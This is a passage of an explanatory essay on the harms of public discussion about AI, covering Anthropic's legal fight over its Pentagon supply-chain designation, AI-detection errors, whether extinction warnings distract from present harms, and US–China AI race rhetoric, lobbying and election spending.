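Speaking about the risks of AI can also hurt a company's business. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Negotiations failed, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved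 for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

Anthropic challenged the decisions in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct in dispute | Sabotage or subversion | Manipulating how a product works |
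| Did the court find retaliation? | Yes | No |
| Result | The court struck down the designation and blocked the government-wide ban | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. An internal Pentagon memo gave the company's dealings with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the government's technical case rested on a belief, which it later abandoned, that Anthropic could still access its models after delivering them. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract after the ban, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. She concluded that officials had wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance".

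The appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority said it had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions and "no quarrel" with the California judge's conclusions. But the law at issue did not require a bad motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had manipulated how the product worked by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that this was enough under the law. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim under the same law.

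The harm from discussion is whatever Anthropic would have avoided by keeping the same restrictions but saying nothing in public. Under the appeals court's reasoning, the Pentagon could still have removed Claude from its systems, because the restrictions alone justified that. Under Lin's findings, a quieter Anthropic would probably have avoided the wider penalties, including Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with it. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that, according to the company, the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation. Only part of that loss would come from its public statements, and the company's estimate was also part of its legal case.

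The line between speech and conduct is in dispute. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), the California ruling did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are protected speech. If those choices are protected, more of the loss would count as punishment for speaking.

The speech that angered the government concerned surveillance and weapons, but opponents have since used Anthropic's broader warnings against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that when the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, a think tank aligned with Trump urged the judges to refuse, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats posed by advanced AI. A company that calls its technology dangerous gives its opponents a reason to treat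 the company as dangerous too. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings three times since 2018.

### Are warnings a form of advertising?

Some critics think AI companies profit from talking about danger. Luccioni and LaCroix compare public fear of AI to a moral panic, in which officials and newspapers exaggerate the threat from some unpopular group. They think this panic is unusual because AI developers are among the main people spreading it. A chief executive who says that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is immensely powerful, which may impress investors and customers. Luccioni and LaCroix add that protesters can unintentionally help the companies by treating "AI" as a single unstoppable force, as the companies do.

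Anthropic's losses do not refute this, since a warning could attract investors and still offend the Pentagon. The executives' sincerity also matters little. A warning advertises AI if it makes people think the technology is more capable and therefore more worth paying for, and an honest warning can do that as well as a cynical one.

The experiment by Hou and colleagues is again the closest thing to a test. Its participants read alarming articles, including one that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. If such articles work as advertisements, readers should expect more from AI afterward, but these readers' expectations about AI replacing human workers hardly changed, which is some evidence against the charge. However, investors may respond differently from ordinary readers, and Hou and colleagues did not ask anyone to buy a product or a share. Luccioni and LaCroix argue from incentives,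 and nobody seems to have measured how much money the warnings have raised.

### People accused of using AI

Talk about AI can also damage the reputations of people who have not used it. In late 2022 a moderator of a large art forum on Reddit banned the illustrator Ben Moran for posting a picture that the moderator took to be AI-made. When Moran offered to show the working files, the moderator replied, "I don't believe you", and added that it did not matter if Moran had painted the picture, because the design looked so much like AI work.

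In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT cannot reliably recognise its own writing, but the instructor withheld grades based on its answers. The university later said that nobody had failed the class or missed graduation as a result, that it had cleared several students, and that one had admitted using ChatGPT. The harm came largely from misuse of a product. Public discussion contributed only if it had made the instructor more suspicious of students, or more confident in the chatbot, than the facts justified.

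Software built to detect AI writing makes similar mistakes, and they affect some writers more than others. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English-language test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as AI-written, but they classified essays by American schoolchildren almost perfectly. Detectors have changed since then, but even a low error rate can hurt many people. If a university checks 20,000 honest essays and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, 200 students face an accusation.

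Suspicion of AI use might lower the value of someone's work even without a formal accusation. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) found that people valued pictures less when a label said they were AI-made, even if people could not tell them from human-made ones. An artist could therefore lose sales if customers wrongly believed such a label. The experiments used clear labels, and a rumour would probably have a weaker effect. The paper also found a benefit for other artists, because people thought human work more creative when they compared it with work labelled as AI-made.

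## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Some critics think warnings of extinction do harm even if the public keeps believing them, because they draw attention from the damage AI already does. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. They complain that AI companies use their research to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They write that when executives met President Joe Biden in the summer of 2023, the companies made weak voluntary promises, in which they hinted at an apocalypse and ignored real harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that year that putting hypothetical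 harms first diverts money and lawmakers' attention.

An editorial in the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, arguing, among other things, that such talk lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, says that extinction had already come up in the White House and 10 Downing Street.

Talk of extinction could draw attention from present harms even if everyone involved is sincere. Blake Richards and three co-authors, who feared that AI would crowd out climate change and pandemics, pointed out in the magazine Noema that institutions have limited attention and that people look to one another to decide what deserves it. If a few famous scientists start talking about extinction, reporters, donors and politicians may follow. A committee that spends a week on rogue superintelligence has less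 time for problems such as housing discrimination.

The argument combines four claims:

1. Extinction warnings make people more worried about extinction.
2. People who worry more about extinction worry less about present harms.
3. Newspapers, funders and legislatures do less about present harms than they would have done without the warnings.
4. The warnings give AI companies more influence over the rules.

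*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reviews a similar list and finds the argument largely unsupported. One of its authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper comes from one side of the dispute. Claims about individuals are easier to check because researchers can show warnings to some people and not to others.

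### What extinction headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present dangers or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much they would matter. The outcomes included present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

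The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

| What participants rated | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
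| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In February they also made people think it was more capable of causing present harms, which is the opposite of what would happen if the headlines distracted from those harms. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

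The best evidence for distraction comes from May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points. This fall just missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and it did not recur in June. The June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible but a large one is unlikely.

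But survey participants can rate every danger a ten, while an editor who puts one story on the front page has to take another off. Earlier rounds of the experiment also asked people to rank the harms and sign a petition, but the paper's conclusion about distraction rests on the ratings. Participants also answered right after reading, and by 2024 even the control group had already had a year of news about extinction. The experiment therefore measured the immediate effect of five more headlines, which may differ from the effect of the first year of coverage.

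In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present problems. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this result for individuals but leaves open whether such discussion affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

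### Newspapers, searches and grants

Extinction takes up little space in news coverage of AI's harms and risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported some harm or risk from AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal problems and rights, including privacy and discrimination. Only 7.2% covered existential risks, a category that also included loss of control leading to war.

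An AI model sorted the articles and put about 15% of the items checked in a plainly wrong category, so the smaller figures are rough. The study also counted articles equally regardless of prominence, though a front-page interview about extinction may reach more people than a dozen short reports on biased software.

Only 1.9% of the articles mentioned environmental damage, which is a present harm. Outlets that Allaham and colleagues classed as right-wing covered existential risks more than left-wing ones did (9.1% against 6.8%) and the environment less (0.7% against 2.4%). This is what one would expect if coverage of extinction displaced coverage of the environment, but right-wing outlets may simply be less interested in the environment.

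*Examining Popular Arguments* relies on a 2023 review of policies, Google searches and grants for its evidence on public attention and funding. The review estimated how searches for other topics changed as searches about extinction from AI rose. A rise of one standard deviation in extinction searches was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. For most topics, the estimate was too close to zero to show whether searches rose or fell. The method assumes that nothing except general interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which is unlikely to be true. People also look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

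In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years and Hanna's institute $1 million over three years. In August 2023, three months after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years and the institute $1.1 million over two years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say when they would spend it.

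One exception is a two-year, $1 million grant that the MacArthur Foundation made to Hanna's institute in 2021, for which the review lists no renewal. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 decisions may have been under way before the warnings. The grants show that funders did not immediately abandon these groups, but do not rule out a slower shift.

### What legislatures have passed

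American policymakers continued to address present harms after the warnings about extinction. Biden's executive order of October 2023, the first major American policy on AI after those warnings, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it comprehensive. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

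American states have since continued to legislate mostly about present harms. Of the bills from 2025 covered in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), 2.9% concerned frontier or foundation models, the large general-purpose systems at the centre of most extinction warnings, and 5.4% concerned AI safety. Even if every bill in these two categories was about catastrophe, such bills were only about a twelfth of the total. Bills on employment alone made up 9.6%, and bills on automated decisions and other high-risk uses made up 11.7%.

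The pattern is similar for bills that became law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) counts 27 state measures from 2023 to 2025. The Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026) chart lists only two laws on frontier models, one in California and one in New York. The rest cover matters such as chatbots, health care, privacy and hiring.

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, were the busiest area of state AI legislation in 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that fourteen states passed laws on them or on similar products, six under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) puts health care first and adds that new employment laws require audits and impose duties to prevent discrimination.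 Interest in frontier models also grew during this period. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that states were introducing more AI bills than ever, so lawmakers could take up one subject without dropping another.

Connecticut comes closest to an example of distraction. It dropped a broad bill covering AI developers and the organisations that use their systems, and passed a narrower law on frontier developers, chatbots and young people's safety. But the broad version had already failed in two earlier sessions, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), so the frontier rules were probably not why the state dropped it. In the same year, New York's Senate passed a bill against algorithmic discrimination, although the state already had a frontier law.

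Counting the laws a state has passed can't show how many it would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. It might have passed more laws on bias. It might also have passed fewer, since the warnings may have helped convince legislators that they had to deal with AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, now holds a view similar to the second. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Narayanan later said that the distraction argument was wrong, in remarks quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. He thinks that since the 2023 executive order, campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have repeatedly benefited from each other's work, although they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

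### Who gets a hearing

The claim about company influence has more evidence behind it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a United States Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The technology industry supplied more of the 21 witnesses than any other group, and Leach argues that the industry's view of AI shaped what senators thought possible.

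However, the speculation that Leach blames for sidelining present harms was mostly optimistic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but admitted that current systems could not. Senators then repeated such hopes without the qualifications. Even Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had signed the letter calling for a pause, told them that AI with human-level abilities would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said he did not expect a pause.

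If these senators were distracted, the promised benefits probably distracted them more than the threat of extinction did. They also devoted one hearing to journalism and another to election deepfakes. Leach interprets what people said and has no comparison with hearings where nobody mentioned extinction, so the study cannot show whether the warnings helped executives get invited. *Examining Popular Arguments* notes that tobacco and energy executives had plenty of influence over policy while playing down the dangers of their products. Wealthy companies can evidently influence policy without predicting a catastrophe, even if such predictions are good marketing, as some critics charge.

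### Which warnings move people to act

To find out which warnings are most persuasive, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes, with three on each: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

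Of the six themes, messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth.

The distraction argument is that hearing about extinction makes people care less about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues compared the appeal of the two subjects but did not test whether one message weakened the other, so their result does not support this argument. The forced choice also gives only relative scores, so a message that comes last may still motivate some people. And saying that a message would make you write to a politician is much easier than writing to one.

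If anything, the result suggests that talk of extinction does not distract the general public, because a subject that ranks below jobs and children in a direct comparison is unlikely to draw people's attention away from them. Search data in the same paper fit this. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the warnings of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, after news reports about a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

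The paper does suggest that campaigners may waste effort on a message that few people respond to. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want rules against catastrophic risks, recommend campaigning on everyday harms and then pressing for measures that would help with both, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. They admit that such a campaign might achieve only age limits on chatbots. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, some people who worry about extinction have long feared that everyday concerns would push it out of legislation.

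### Where the trade-off is real

When an agenda has a fixed length, time given to extinction leaves less for present harms. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers replied that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. That defence is reasonable if they were, but campaigners against biased AI still had fewer chances to speak to the ministers and executives there.

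Some technical work also helps with only one kind of problem. For instance, removing biased text from training data may do little to stop a future system from escaping human control, so a laboratory with a fixed budget would have to choose between work on bias and work on control.

The distraction argument holds for particular meetings and budgets, where critics can test it by looking at what organisers or managers left out to make room for extinction risk. It is probably wrong about the public. Extinction warnings make people take extinction more seriously, but Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall in concern about anything else. No one has shown that the warnings cause newspapers, funders and legislatures as a whole to neglect present harms, and the state laws passed since 2023 make a large effect hard to believe.

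## The language of an AI race and party politics

American politicians and technology companies often describe AI development as a race against China that one side must win. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Critics say talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, but companies openly use this language of a race to oppose rules against those harms. Race rhetoric does damage if it persuades people to give up consumer protection or scientific cooperation they would otherwise have kept.

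### How talk of a race can start one

Suppose the United States and China each choose either to develop AI carefully, with safety tests and consumer rules, or to race. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with the American score first. Higher scores are better.

| | China takes care | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States takes care | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

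A country that expects its rival to take care should do the same, because it then gets 4 instead of 3. A country that expects its rival to race should race too, because it then gets 2 instead of 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival races, then:

expected score from taking care = 4 × (1 − *p*)

expected score from racing = 3 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p*

Taking care is better as long as *p* is below one-third. Suppose both governments put *p* at 20%, so both take care and each gets 4. Speeches about Chinese ambitions then raise the American estimate to 50%, although nothing in China has changed. The United States now expects 2.5 from racing and 2 from taking care, so it drops its rules and races. Chinese officials see this and race as well. Each country ends up with 2, and American officials can cite China's behaviour as proof that they were right.

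Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, call this kind of self-fulfilling belief a "hyperstition". They connect it with the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look like a threat to another state, the other state responds in kind, and both end up less secure.

The result depends on the scores. If a country got 5 for racing against a careful rival, it would do better to race whatever it believed about the rival, and both countries would race even if nobody had ever talked about a race. Race rhetoric can also change what people think the scores are, since a politician who promises the winner lasting dominance is in effect claiming that the prize is 5 or more.

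Arbel and Tokson think the prize is much smaller, because AI has no finish line and competitors quickly copy the leader. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that recent Chinese models performed within a few per cent of leading American ones at about a tenth of the price.

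Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early account of these dangers in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They acknowledged that the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They suggested describing AI development in ways that would encourage countries to collaborate. Chatham House (2023) added that a state in a hurry might sidestep ethical rules or treat them only as a means of getting ahead.

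### Has the talk made China race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh now argues that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* supports this with Chinese policy documents. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through existing industries and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. The government has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a state-led AGI project would require. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two sources are not independent. But Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, also told a congressional committee that the United States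 would have the decisive advantage if everything depended on computing power and a race to AGI.

This evidence counts against the idea that race rhetoric is self-fulfilling. Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, and if China is still not racing towards AGI, nine years of such talk have not been enough to make it start. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* claims only that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. American alarm in 2017 also followed a Chinese government plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which suggests that the rhetoric began partly as a description of China's ambitions.

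There are some signs of a reaction in China. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the first line of the American plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. This is direct evidence of the mechanism, but it is a single remark that Transformer reports second-hand.

China has responded more visibly to American restrictions on chips. The United States sharply limited Chinese access to advanced chips in October 2022, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted with models that need less computing power. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which each side's measures provoke stronger ones from the other. Chinese companies would have had to adapt to losing the chips even without talk of a race, so the rhetoric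 is responsible only to the extent that it helped get the restrictions adopted.

In the table's terms, the most likely harm so far is therefore one-sided. The rhetoric may have led Americans to give up some caution without leading China to do the same.

### The China argument in lobbying

American companies have used the argument for almost a decade. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind China.

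In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models before release. The website claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and cites competition with China as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, finds that industry also uses this argument against competition and privacy rules. If the argument works, the losers include authors, smaller companies and people whose data the rules would have protected.

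*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) concludes that talk of an arms race has fostered deregulation, and quotes politicians from both parties. The quotations show that the arms-race argument was popular, but not that it changed anyone's vote. The argument failed at least once, in 2025, when lobbyists and advertisements used it to support a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI and Congress did not adopt the ban.

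People also use the race argument to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling chips to China so that America stays ahead, while the chipmaker Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) points out that race rhetoric ties AI to national security, which can encourage the government to review and license American models. A researcher at the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But if lobbyists mention China in support of nearly every proposal, doing so cannot explain why some succeed and others fail.

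### The executive order of May 2026

One case comes close to showing the argument's effect. In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order in response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit security flaws in software. Under the draft, companies could voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models up to 90 days before release, so that agencies could prepare defences for banks, hospitals and other vulnerable systems. It explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

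On 21 May, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) quotes him as saying that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* cites reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned that morning to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China.

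An adviser made the argument, and the president repeated it and dropped the order on the same day. But Trump heard other arguments too. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, relaying the Washington Post, reports that Sacks and technology executives said companies would feel forced to use the voluntary system. Sacks also warned that a later government could abuse it. Some officials cited China as a reason to keep the review. The Post named Elon Musk and Zuckerberg among the callers, but Musk said he spoke to Trump only after the decision, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* adds that the industry feared for its profits and that Trump did not say which parts of the order he disliked.

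Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found that it cut the review period from 90 days to 30 but kept much of the rest. Sacks supported the new version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Downsized AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

Competition with China had not eased in those twelve days, so it evidently did not rule out government review. It may have shortened the review, since a shorter one delays new models less. But companies worried only about profits would also have wanted a shorter review, and The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that some had asked for 14 days. At most, the China argument could plausibly have caused the twelve-day delay and the loss of 60 days of voluntary access to each model. How much that matters depends on how many security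 flaws the agencies would have found in the extra time, which nobody knows.

The China argument decided the matter only if Trump would have acted differently had Sacks left it out and made his other points. A record of the calls might help show whether he would have. For legislation, a researcher could give congressional staff the same briefing on a bill, include the China argument in a randomly chosen half of the copies, and compare the staff's recommendations.

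### Hostility towards people of Chinese origin

Race rhetoric might also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI policy. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) argues that this rhetoric revives older European and American fears of being overrun or controlled by China. In McInerney's account, it also presents the United States and China as opposed civilisations, which makes peaceful cooperation hard to imagine.

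The evidence is interpretive. McInerney uses ideas from Asian American studies to show how today's language draws on earlier racist language. An essay on "AI nationalism" published by the AI Now Institute makes a related case using a similar approach. Such work can show that two ways of speaking are alike, and it identifies a harm worth looking for, but it does not measure whether people who hear about an AI race become more hostile to their Chinese American neighbours or colleagues. An experiment could give two groups articles with the same facts about Chinese AI, only one of which uses AI-race language, then ask both groups about people of Chinese origin. It would need careful design, because tariffs and other disputes with China could produce the same hostility.

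The evidence is clearer that politicians who favour cooperation attract suspicion. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign.

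Scientists who expect similar treatment may avoid joint work, but showing this would require a count of abandoned projects. Governments also restrict contact for their own reasons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Cooperation is still possible, however. The Wall Street Journal reported in the same week as Transformer's article that the two governments were considering official talks on AI.

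### The case for naming the rivalry

Defenders of the language reply that the rivalry is real and the public should hear about it. The chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party has called Chinese smuggling of advanced AI chips "a pervasive threat" (Rosen, *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, 2026). Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on its model's answers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies must stay ahead because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power between countries.

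The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, attributes the contest to the two governments' different aims for the world order. It also argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations. If so, an American promise of restraint might leave the United States with the 0 in the table. A warning that China was already racing would then help Americans choose correctly.

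Much of this is persuasive. Lawmakers who decide whether to allow chip exports need to know what the Chinese military could do with the chips, and they would make worse decisions if everyone avoided the subject for fear of sounding hostile. But the same facts have very little bearing on whether Americans should have weaker privacy laws. Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race but agree that an American lead is worth having. They want regulators to weigh its value against the drawbacks, as they do for medicines and cars. On this view, talk of a race becomes harmful when people use it as a reason to stop weighing the lead against other considerations.

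Evidence could in principle show whether race rhetoric helps cause the rivalry or only describes it. If it only describes the rivalry, each country's spending and rules should follow changes in chips, military plans and AI capabilities, and should change little in response to speeches. If it helps cause the rivalry, spending should rise and rules should weaken after increases in race rhetoric, even in periods with no new export controls or technical breakthroughs. Internal government papers should also cite the other side's statements as a reason to hurry. Chinese papers would be especially informative but are unlikely to become public soon.

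### Are voters dividing by party?

Race rhetoric has supporters in both American parties. In the Senate, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Chuck Schumer have both warned about falling behind China. Voters in the two parties also seem to agree, but mostly in their worry about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only about 10% of each were more excited than concerned, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million*.

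The public does not generally share the priorities of AI race rhetoric either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries which kinds of AI rules they preferred. On average they favoured safety over innovation and international rules over national ones. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

It is less clear how much AI matters to voters. In exit polls for the November 2026 midterm elections, 56% of American voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But just before the election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported that voters did not yet rank AI high among their issues. The questions probably explain much of the difference, since a voter can call AI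 a major factor and still rank it below other issues, such as food prices.

A partisan split may have begun among politicians. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Altman and Musk asked the industry to slow down. Two days later Trump rejected the idea and said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Some House Democrats then asked the Republican speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). But some prominent Trump supporters also want limits on AI.

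Voters were worried before this dispute began, so the dispute cannot have caused their worry. It is unclear whether politicians have since started to divide voters along party lines. Pollsters could find out by interviewing the same people before and after politicians' statements about AI. If Republicans became less worried after Trump's remarks and Democrats did not, he probably influenced Republicans. If the gap between the parties had opened before his remarks, he may have been following his voters.

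### What AI money bought

Companies and investors have spent heavily on the same elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, favours a single set of national rules for AI. It raised $125 million in 2025 from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that a rival group, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, to support candidates who want more government oversight.

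This money does not divide neatly by party. In June the three candidates who had benefited most from Leading the Future were all Democrats, although several of its main donors support Trump, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Many of the advertisements did not discuss AI. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. If such an advertisement helps elect someone who weakens consumer protection, the harm comes from political spending, not from anything said about AI.

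The spending had mixed results. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had backed AI regulation, and he lost his primary for a seat in Congress. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the industry's preferred candidate lost a Senate race in South Carolina. These results are poor evidence of what the money achieved, since Leading the Future mostly supported candidates who were already likely to win. The spending may have had more influence on politicians who saw what happened to Bores and decided to avoid the subject.

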